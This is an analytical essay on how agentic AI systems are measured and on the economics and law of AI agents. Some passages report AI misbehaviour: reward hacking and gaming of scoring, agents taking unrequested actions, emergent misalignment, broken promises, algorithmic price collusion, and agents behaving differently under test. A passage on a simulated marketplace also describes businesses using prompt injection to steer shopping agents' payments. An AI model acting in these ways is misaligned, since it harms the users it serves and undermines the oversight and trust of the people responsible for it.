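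The grades also depend on how the system is set up. If the travel company changes its booking system so that the customer has to approve every payment, the system has less autonomy, even though the model is the same. If the company gives the system her credit card and access to her calendar, its efficacy rises. So the deployer decides how much agency the system has, at least as much as the developer does.

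The grading involves a good deal of judgement. Comprehensive control of a simulation rates a 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale. AlphaGo masters its simulated environment completely, but they give it a 1 because it can't alter the rules of Go. That seems reasonable, though another rater could easily have decided otherwise. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scale as initial guidance and call for proper measurement. One measure they suggest for goal complexity is how long people take to do the tasks that a system can complete.

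### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has built the best-known measure of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it works. METR has a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check automatically. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got credit by exploiting the scoring, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

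p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t = h, the formula gives one half. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours completes four-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% horizon is four hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's original suite. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

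Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually doesn't. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the data show that its horizon is long but put almost no upper limit on it. The 80% horizon is more reliable because it falls among shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart as four hours.

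The choice of tasks affects the estimates even well below 16 hours. METR (2026) reported that moving to a larger suite raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The new suite also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

Growth in time horizons is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. It would therefore have been a mistake to read the early part of METR's curve as steady growth in agency.

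The more serious limit is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and most need no knowledge of a particular company or its customers. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, gives evidence on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.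 The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI agents have become much better at choosing how to achieve a goal when someone else has defined success. There is less evidence that they have improved at deciding what would count as success, which is closer to what people mean by setting goals.

### Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimated that, among successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed a human to intervene at least once. A November update found that agents succeeded on their own more often in October than in March. Their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

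The success rates behind these averages varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that agents needed close supervision, because work that looked complete could contain mistakes that people had to work hard to correct.

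The rise since March may also overstate the improvement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the rise could come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If researchers learn what agents do well and give them more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the agents stay the same. For the September figures, OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain.

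Naam argues that figures like these show how badly benchmarks exaggerate. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after he adjusts the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. But part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed. METR's times come from people new to the task, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. If the full tenfold difference applied, a gap of about three- to fourfold would remain, and messier work could account for much of that.

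The length of task an agent can handle also depends heavily on how reliable it must be. OpenAI's agents succeed nearly half the time at tasks of two to four hours, but they reach a success rate of four in five only at tasks of about a quarter of an hour. A researcher who can throw away failed attempts may be happy to assign the longer tasks, while someone who lets an agent spend her money probably wants to keep to the shorter ones.

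The companies fairly consistently report that people set the goals. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a tiny share of what its agents wrote. For GPT-6 Astra, released that month, researchers who worked on the main stage of training credited people with every central idea. By GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Infobae, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Contributing ideas on a problem that someone else has chosen still shows less agency than choosing the problem.

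METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, according to staff, research there advanced mainly with help from AI rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

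All these figures measure how well agents do what people ask. In 2026, agents under test also took actions that nobody had asked for. OpenAI paused some of its training after one such incident, which involved the company Hugging Face. Such incidents are good evidence that agents can choose means that the people directing them neither specified nor wanted. They are weaker evidence that agents have goals of their own, since a system that pursued its assigned task too single-mindedly could behave the same way.

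### Is agency something a system can have more of?

All of this assumes that agency is a property of the system, and that one system can have more of it than another. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) rejects both assumptions. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, it argues that agency is a status people give to one another, and sometimes to things, when dealing with them. It quotes the anthropologist Laura Ahearn: "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In some languages, such as Samoan, grammar can show whether a speaker sees someone as actively causing an event. In one experiment with ChatGPT, some participants came to regard it as an agent and others didn't. Since they were all talking to the same kind of chatbot, the model alone could not explain the difference.

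Timaite and Castelle describe agency in terms of flexibility and accountability, and argue that a definition without accountability fails to capture agency. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. They reviewed six definitions of an agent from 1990s AI research. All six included control and composition, but only one included any form of accountability, a duty to return favours.

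Timaite and Castelle think that talk of increasingly agentic AI is convenient for companies. A travel company that calls its booking system an agent can blame the agent for a mistake. They call this "agency washing" and suggest some questions for anyone tempted by it. Would you blame the system for a failure, and would the blame achieve anything? Can the system answer for what it did, given that a model's explanations after the fact may have little to do with how it reached its output? Would you give it a present and expect one back?

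Evidence from 2026 suggests that accountability still rests with developers rather than with the agents themselves. When its agents misbehaved, OpenAI published an account of what had happened and paused training. Nobody expected the agents to apologise or pay for the damage. Blaming an agent still achieves little. Developers can now give agents a memory that carries a correction over to the next job, but this is closer to changing a setting than to reprimanding an employee.

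Timaite and Castelle's claim that agency can't increase is harder to accept. They count flexibility as part of agency, and flexibility varies between systems. A model that can compose eight hours' worth of steps toward a goal is more flexible than one that loses track of its goal after five minutes, regardless of what anyone thinks of either model. They can reply that this is only flexibility, and that "agency" is the wrong word for it without accountability, but then the disagreement is mostly about the word.

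Economists have their own reason to resist the relational view of agency. Their textbooks often begin with Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, deciding how to divide his day between fishing and mending his nets. Nobody can hold him to account, yet he has goals and limited time, and he picks one option over another. A view that denied him agency because he was alone would be an odd basis for a theory of choice. But the relational view is more useful to someone who wants to know whom to sue over a wrong booking, because learning that the software is flexible helps her little.

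### Is AI just a tool?

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) calls this an increasingly common error. She defends framing AI as a tool that people use for their own purposes, rather than as a competitor that displaces them or a collaborator that works alongside them.

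Her argument depends on a demanding account of agency. An agent must act with forethought and intention, regulate its own conduct, and reflect on itself, and she holds that current machines can't do these things. She argues that treating AI as a competitor takes agency away from people and appears to give it to machines, when it goes to whoever designs and controls them. Treating AI as a collaborator is a subtler mistake, in her view, because genuine collaboration needs parties of similar status, each capable of intentional action and moral responsibility. She thinks treating AI as a tool keeps people in charge of what it is for.

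The evidence suggests that AI agents still depend on people to decide what is worth doing. People set the priorities at OpenAI, and the weakest results in METR's November tests came from work that required this kind of judgement. But agents do appear to show some forethought. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts. To complete such a task, an agent has to plan, notice that the plan has failed and change it.

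Margaryan warns against equating algorithmic functionality with agency, and she could reply that this is only a machine running an algorithm. But if no behaviour could count as forethought in a machine, then her claim is about what underlies the behaviour, and no test of what machines can do could support or refute it. The claim may matter a great deal for whether AI has moral standing, but it matters much less for predicting what the system will do, such as which flight it will book.

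Margaryan also cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. Their advice would be unnecessary if AI could never act as a proxy, and the Lisbon system already does. Margaryan worries that people who depend on such systems will come to rely on their built-in logic and lose some autonomy. A customer who never chooses her own flights may stop noticing that she always stays near the airport. That could be a good reason to make the system ask more questions, whether one calls it a tool or an agent.

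Unless an agent must have purposes of its own, something can be both a tool and an agent, much as a guide dog is a working aid for its owner and still decides when it is safe to cross.

### What economic analysis needs

Economists have never required much of an agent, as Debreu's abstract definition shows. They treat a company as a single decision-maker that seeks profit, without assuming it has a mind apart from the people in it. They need only goal-directed choice that is regular enough for them to predict how a change in options or prices will change behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise say that their account of AI agency doesn't require mental states like those of people. Even Timaite and Castelle note that their idea of agency is separate from the principal-agent relationship in law and economics.

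The Lisbon system meets this standard. If the Wednesday fare goes up by €60, the system will look for a cheaper hotel or a different flight, and an economist can model that response without knowing whether the system has an inner life. Experiments with AI systems in markets can then test the economist's model.

A system can fail even this low standard. An agent that books a different trip each time it gets the same request is hard to describe as pursuing anything. Economists can handle some inconsistency by adding random error to a model of choice, as they do for people. This works less well when the errors depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as how the customer phrased her request.

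It may also be unclear whose goal the system is pursuing. The customer wants a convenient trip, the travel company may earn more from certain hotels, and the developer's training has left the model with habits that neither the customer nor the company chose. All three can affect which room it books. The customer still decides whether to go to Lisbon, and the travel company decides how much the system may spend without asking her.

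## What changes in economics when the thing bought makes choices?

The customer sees very little of how the travel company and the developer influence her booking. Economists distinguish two kinds of information that a buyer may lack. Hidden quality is a fact about the product that the seller knows and the buyer doesn't, such as a weak hinge on a suitcase. Hidden action is something an agent does out of the buyer's sight after being hired, such as skipping half the airlines to finish work early.

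Warranties work well when buyers can't judge quality before they buy. Suppose a good suitcase breaks within a year 2% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and a replacement costs the seller €100. A one-year warranty then costs the seller on average €2 per good suitcase and €20 per bad one. If buyers will pay €10 more for a suitcase with a warranty, only the maker of good suitcases gains by offering it, so buyers can infer that a suitcase with a warranty is probably good. Reputation also helps buyers judge quality, because quality stays the same long enough for earlier buyers to report it.

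A warranty does little to protect the Friday travel agent's customer, because the trip took place, nothing broke, and the customer can't tell whether a cheaper flight existed.

AI systems raise both problems, hidden quality and hidden action. A model's rate of misreading dates is hidden quality, which the travel company can test for before signing a contract. Which hotels the system passed over last night is hidden action. If a system never changed and met only situations its buyer had tested, its hidden actions would just be hidden quality showing up later. But a developer can update a model every week, while a suitcase maker can't alter a suitcase once the customer has taken it home.

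### Why paying by results fails

The usual solution to hidden action is to tie the agent's pay to results. Suppose a company pays a human travel agent a flat fee to arrange a trip. A careless search turns up a trip for €850. A careful search turns up an equally good one for €700, but takes effort that the agent values at €60. The flat fee gives him no reason to search carefully. If the company instead gives him €850 and lets him keep whatever he doesn't spend, a careful search earns him €150 for €60 of effort. The company can charge him €80 up front, and both will still be better off.

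Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe this in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* as selling the project to the agent. It can work perfectly if the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money to pay the lump sum, but an AI system has no money. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that today's agents can't own assets, receive payment directly or be meaningfully fined, and proposes giving them digital wallets. A wallet wouldn't be enough, though, because a bonus changes behaviour only if training has made the system respond to its balance.

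On the other hand, some of the reasons for incentive pay may disappear. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle design AI agents that have no tendency to shirk. The booking system might still skip airlines if its training rewarded finishing quickly, but the fault would then lie with whoever trained it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare training to writing a contract. A developer often trains a system with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, which serves the same purpose as a human agent's pay. On this view, selling the project to an AI means giving it a reward that reflects everything the principal cares about. The developer can do this, unlike the customer or a court, and the deployer can add instructions and limits. Money therefore has to reach the developer or the deployer, since they own things and can change the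 system.

### Instructions with gaps

Even a developer who is paid to get the reward right will get it wrong in places. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards routinely fail to capture everything the developer wants, for the same reasons that contracts between people are incomplete. Nobody can think of every circumstance, writing them all down costs too much, and some things that matter are impossible to measure.

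Measuring one part of a job better can make the whole job worse. Economists have found that mechanics who are paid for each completed repair tell customers they need repairs they don't need. A travel company that rewards its AI system for low prices could similarly end up with cheap rooms an hour from the meeting. The company may do better to reward low prices less strongly, so that things that are harder to measure, such as convenience, still count.

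People fill many gaps in contracts without being told how. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention the vase in her path. She walks around it because she knows that breaking it would be wrong and that she might lose money, her job or her reputation. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over.

That example dates from 2018. Language models now learn from a vast amount of human writing, so a modern system will usually recognise, as the worker would, that its user wants the vase left standing. But unlike the worker, it has no job or savings to lose, and its motive for acting on that knowledge is whatever its training happened to produce.

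Training can also produce behavior that nobody intended. Hadfield and Koh describe a model that researchers trained to write computer code with security flaws. The model then suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. A travel company that adjusts a model to sell more hotel rooms may also change how the model behaves in other tasks.

### Steering a purchase

A developer can profit from leaving a gap between what its agent chooses and what is best for the user. Suppose a shopping agent can choose between two offers for its user. Offer A is worth €100 to her and costs €70, so she would gain €30. Offer B is worth €90 and costs €75, so she would gain €15. The agent should pick A, but B's seller pays the developer €5 for each sale, so the developer has set up the agent to pick B. The user gains €15 less than she would have with A, and she probably never finds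 out, because B is still worth more to her than she paid.

If each seller's costs are €60, the full effect of the switch is as follows.

| Who | Gain if the agent picks A | Gain if the agent picks B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | €30 | €15 | −€15 |
| Developer | €0 | €5 | +€5 |
| Seller of A | €10 | €0 | −€10 |
| Seller of B | €0 | €10 | +€10 |
| Total | €40 | €30 | −€10 |

A small payment can therefore cause much larger damage. To deter the developer, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the €5 payment. If the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must be at least €50. Making the developer only repay the user's €15 would cost it €1.50 on average, so steering would still be profitable. Repayment alone would work only if at least one case in three were detected.

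Reputation could deter some steering without a fine. If a user who discovers the steering cancels her subscription, and her future fees are worth more than €50 to the developer, the developer has a reason not to steer her. This deterrent is weaker when the user deals with a travel company and has never heard of the developer. *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, notes that users can't see whether an agent has an incentive to promote "sponsored" products, and that the company has no incentive to tell them.

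An inspector can send a thousand similar requests to the same AI agent in one evening and look for a pattern, which nobody could do with a human travel agent. Suppose each steered purchase has an independent 10% chance of exposing the whole practice. A developer that plans to steer 20 purchases and expects to collect €100 then has about an 88% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.9²⁰). A single penalty of about €114, or less than €6 per purchase, is enough to offset the expected gain. The inspector's advantage shrinks if the developer steers only certain customers, or if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it.

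Another safeguard is to make the agent ask the user. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign of how well its goals match the user's, because a badly aligned system loses more from interruptions. An honest shopping agent loses only a little time by showing the user both A and B, while a steering agent loses the sale of B. They also note that a system could get around this by asking only when the answer won't hurt it. For example, the agent could show B next to an offer C that is worth €80 and costs €80, and the user would happily approve B.

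The developer weighs €5 against a possible €50, so an economist can still treat the AI system as a product and the developer as the user's agent. That becomes harder when nobody decided to favour B. The system might prefer B because its training data contained praise for that brand, or because B's seller has learned what kind of description sways it. There is then no payment to uncover, but the user still loses €15.

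### Do economists' models of choice fit AI?

Economists would normally predict such choices by assuming that the chooser has stable preferences and acts on them. Hadfield and Koh think this assumption fits AI better than one might expect. Developers build AI systems by optimisation, and computer science's standard model of an AI agent is a special case of a decision problem that economists already study. In several experiments, language models have chosen much as textbook agents would, weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. When they choose differently, they sometimes show the same biases as people.

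Hadfield and Koh still resist just replacing people with AI agents in existing economic models. A system may be optimising something, but neither its developer nor its user can be sure what. Other researchers have questioned whether language models' preferences are stable, and few have studied how the models update their beliefs. Hadfield and Koh also cite poor scores on tests of economic reasoning, though the models tested date from 2024 and have long been outdated.

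They also point to differences between AI agents and people that better models won't remove. A developer can copy an agent a million times, and the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. An agent's owner can change its preferences overnight. Small differences from human behaviour may also grow when many agents respond to one another, so a model that predicts one shopper well could still mispredict the market.

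### Cheaper search and bargaining

In the 1930s the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly, since someone has to find a seller, haggle and write a contract. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to cut these costs dramatically. They also expect new frictions, including congestion and sellers who make their prices harder to compare, and they leave open whether people will be better off overall.

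If hotels charge prices spread evenly between €60 and €100 for the same room, the lowest of n quotes averages 60 + 40/(n + 1) euros. A customer who spends €1.50 worth of her time on each quote does best to collect four, and the lowest averages €68. If an AI agent can get each quote at a cost of two cents, she does best to have it collect 44, and the average lowest price falls to just under €61. She saves about €7 on the room and the time she would have spent collecting quotes. But the hotels answer eleven times as many enquiries for each booking, and they may start to ignore them, charge for them or give vague answers.

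The gain also depends on how accurately the agent represents what the buyer wants. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search an unlimited pool of possible partners for the people they represent. If enough characteristics matter, even small errors in the clones lead to a worse match than meeting just two people in person. Choosing a hotel room involves fewer relevant characteristics than choosing a spouse, so shopping agents should do better than matchmaking agents.

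AI agents can make bargaining cheaper, but it can still fail even if every agent follows its instructions. A negotiator who is in no hurry to agree tends to get a better deal, so each side has a reason to choose a stubborn one. If a buyer values something at €100 and it costs the seller €80, there is €20 to share. If each side sets its agent to insist on a gain of at least €15, there is no deal, and both lose the gain they could have shared. People could always hire stubborn lawyers, but a stubborn AI agent is much easier to specify.

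The effect of cheaper transactions on firms is also unclear. Coase argued that a company buys from outside when that costs less than organising the work itself. AI agents that find and supervise suppliers would therefore push companies to buy more from outside. But Hadfield and Koh note that agents could also make it easier to coordinate work inside a company, which would let companies grow and enter new industries. An economist who treated AI only as a cheaper input could miss both effects.

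### A market run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to see how agents would trade. Language models acted as assistant agents, which bought for customers, and as service agents, which sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as flautas and live music. Assistants could search, exchange messages with businesses, receive proposals and pay.

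The score for a purchase was

U = V × F − P,

where V is what the customer's need is worth, F is one if the purchase meets every requirement and zero if it doesn't, and P is the price. An assistant that bought the right dish from a restaurant without live music therefore scored nothing for it and still lost the price.

When the software gave assistants the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models did worse, but asking questions still helped them do better than a shopper who didn't know about amenities and bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

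When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total customer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. This is a problem for the hotel calculation, in which the customer gains because her agent compares 44 quotes.

Assistants also tended to accept the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first of several equal offers does no harm, so the harm depends on how often a better one arrives later. If real agents behaved this way, businesses would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in good food or low prices.

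Some businesses in the experiment cheated by claiming fake awards, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or writing descriptions that looked like instructions to the AI, a technique known as prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the business that used prompt injection. A business that does this steers the AI's choices without paying its developer, so a ban on commissions would not stop it.

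The experiment provides little evidence about conflicts of interest, because every assistant had instructions to serve its customer. Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes rather than bad incentives. The market was also static, so no business could build a reputation and no assistant could learn from a bad meal. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well compare more offers, but confirming that would require running the test again.

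### A shop with real money

In Project Vend, a less controlled experiment, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some items below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. In a later phase, newer models with better tools and procedures ran the business much more successfully, but people could still persuade them to make bad decisions.

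The losses fell on Anthropic, which could then change the model, its tools and its instructions. The theory recommends this arrangement for an agent that owns nothing. But an office shop is weak evidence about ordinary retail. Many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could get away with, and no human shopkeeper served the same customers for comparison.

### Agents that need to earn their keep

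In both of those cases, people told the agents to buy or sell. Zhang and Shang (*AI Agent Economics*, 2026) tested whether agents would start to trade and lend without being told to. They created 24 small worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it used its model, and shut down permanently when it ran out. Without gaining more energy, it would run out in less than 13 days of the 25-day run. It could gain 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day. Agents could also talk, vote for a leader and give each other energy.

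In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers. Many were small gifts that kept another agent going. Of the 34 transfers to agents that couldn't pay the next day's charge, 32 gave them enough to pay it. Some agents made loans, and others promised work in exchange for votes. One candidate promised another agent one of the day's three tasks, but after winning the election it gave the tasks to others and later admitted breaking the promise.

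Zhang and Shang also tested the effect of giving election winners real power. In half of the main worlds the winner assigned the puzzles, and in the other half a computer assigned them at random. Giving winners this power increased inequality among the agents by 0.085 on an index that runs from zero to just under one. It also reduced the number of days on which work went unassigned. The result only just met the standard of evidence they had set in advance.

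When energy no longer mattered for survival, transfers fell to one, from 41 in four matched worlds, though agents kept competing for the puzzles. Removing the instruction to survive had much less effect. This suggests that agents respond to a balance when it limits what they can do next, so an AI with a wallet might not be indifferent to how much is in it. Four worlds are too few to show how widely this holds.

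The paper can't show that trade arises from nothing, because the models had read many descriptions of loans and elections, and the software gave them buttons for voting and transferring energy. Zhang and Shang report that agents made no transfers when there was no work, but this result comes from a single world in which the agents all stopped with energy left over, so they may not have needed help. The agents also had no customers, so their behaviour shows how AI systems might deal with one another, but not whether they would be loyal to someone who had hired them.

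### Pricing algorithms that collude

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may also learn to keep prices high. Economists call this tacit collusion when sellers do it without any agreement. Suppose two hotels near the airport each earn €6,000 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €10,000 that week, but the other then cuts its price too, and each earns €4,000 a week from then on. Let δ be how much a hotel values next week's profit relative to this week's. Keeping the price high pays if

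6,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10,000 + 4,000δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3. A patient hotel therefore won't undercut, even if the owners have never spoken. Software that checks the rival's price every hour makes this easier to sustain, because the extra profit from undercutting lasts an hour instead of a week.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning algorithms setting prices in a simulated market could learn to keep them above the competitive level, though nobody had programmed them to collude. When one algorithm cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that pricing agents built on language models also reached high prices, and that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high.

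These were laboratory markets, but Hadfield and Koh also point to evidence from Germany, where petrol stations began to use algorithmic pricing in 2017. They are less sure what causes the high prices. Some algorithms may punish price cuts, as in the hotel example, while others may settle on high prices only because they never tried low ones for long enough. The remedy depends on the cause, since in the second case forcing the algorithms to experiment more moves prices back toward the competitive level.

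AI agents may even be able to keep prices high without repeated dealings. If two agents can read each other's code, each can follow the rule "keep the price high if the other program is identical to this one". Neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other would then cut its price as well. People can't make this kind of commitment because they can't read each other's minds.

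Treating the pricing software as a product is still useful, because collusion could be a selling point. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that one company sells agents to several competing firms and that those agents keep prices high when they interact. Each firm would see only a tool that raised its profits. But to explain those profits, an economist would have to look at how the copies of the software respond to each other.

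### Separate or open markets

Fast-moving agents can also cause trouble without anyone profiting. In the "flash crash" of 2010, US shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) fear that a similar crash could start among AI agents and spread. They classify agent markets by whether somebody designed them or they grew on their own, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They think the world is drifting toward a large agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human one.

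One alternative is a partly separate market in which agents pay each other in their own currency. If two agents wanted the same holiday flat for their users, one could give way in return for credit to spend on something its user cares about more. Regulators could limit how quickly people exchange this currency for ordinary money, so that a crash in the agents' market would do less damage to the wider economy.

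Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, since the flat and the holidaymakers are in the real world. Keeping the markets apart also requires companies to cooperate, because a company that lets its agents trade freely in the ordinary economy will attract customers from one that doesn't.

Inequality is a problem in either kind of market. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If a wealthy customer's agent saves her 10% on every purchase and a poorer customer's agent saves him 4%, a dollar would buy more for her than for him, and the gap would recur in each of the many small negotiations that agents might carry out in a day.

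### Amazon against Perplexity

Companies are already fighting over how open markets should be to agents. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep the agent out of its shop, and the dispute went to court. Amazon said the agent was a security risk. It also said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

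A federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon in March 2026, but an appeals court overturned the ban on 4 August. The judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win under a federal computer-hacking law, because Perplexity's users, rather than the company, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*). They also said a ban "would impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

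The agent could therefore keep shopping as of September, but Amazon could still argue its case in the lower court because the August ruling concerned only the temporary ban. The ruling also didn't settle who is legally bound when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Perplexity says that Amazon's real objection is that AI agents don't look at advertisements. Perplexity has an interest in saying so, but the claim makes economic sense. Sellers pay Amazon to put their products where shoppers will notice them, a more visible version of the €5 payment in the steering example. An agent that ignores sponsored listings could save its user from paying more for a worse product, but its developer could also collect such payments in Amazon's place. Marginal Revolution's *Will there be a Coasean singularity?* reprints a summary in which Shahidi and colleagues say that much will depend on whether agents work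 within platforms or across them. An agent that works across several shops can compare Amazon's price with a rival's, while Amazon has less reason to have its own agent do so.

### Whose preferences does a purchase reveal?

Economists usually learn what people want by watching what they buy. If a shopper pays €75 for B when she could have had A for €70, they infer that B is worth at least €5 more to her than A. In the steering example, B is worth €10 less to her than A, so the estimate is off by at least €15, the amount the steering cost her. A seller who relies on the same sales figures may stop making A.

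Human shoppers also make mistakes and fall for advertising, so purchases have never been a perfect guide to what people want. AI agents add a new difficulty, because one developer's choices can shift millions of purchases in the same direction. The data then reflect a mixture of what users asked for, what earns the deployer money and what training happened to favour. Researchers can try to separate these by asking users to choose for themselves in a random sample of cases, or by sending the same request through several agents.

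An agent that departs from its user's preferences doesn't always harm her. Hadfield and Koh describe models in which an AI's biased recommendations push a monopolist to lower its price. Suppose an agent refuses any room over €80, even when its user would pay €90. She will sometimes miss a room she would have liked. But if enough travellers use agents like this, hotels may find it more profitable to charge €80, and most of those travellers will pay less than if their agents had copied their preferences perfectly.

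## Is AI a product in law?

When an AI agent injures its user or costs her money, who has to pay depends partly on whether the law counts the agent as a product. Strict liability applies to defective products, whereas a company that provides a service usually owes compensation only if it was careless.

If a suitcase handle snaps on a staircase and the traveller falls and breaks her wrist, she doesn't have to show that anyone at the factory did anything wrong, only that the handle was defective and that this made her fall. If a human travel agent books her into a hotel with a dangerous staircase, she has to show that a reasonably careful agent would have known about the danger.

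Ideas and information get even more protection. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

Lawyers can find support for treating an AI system as a product, a service or a source of information. It resembles a product because its developer builds it in advance and supplies identical copies. It resembles a service because it works out a new answer for each customer, and a source of information because much of its output is words.

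### How a design-defect claim works

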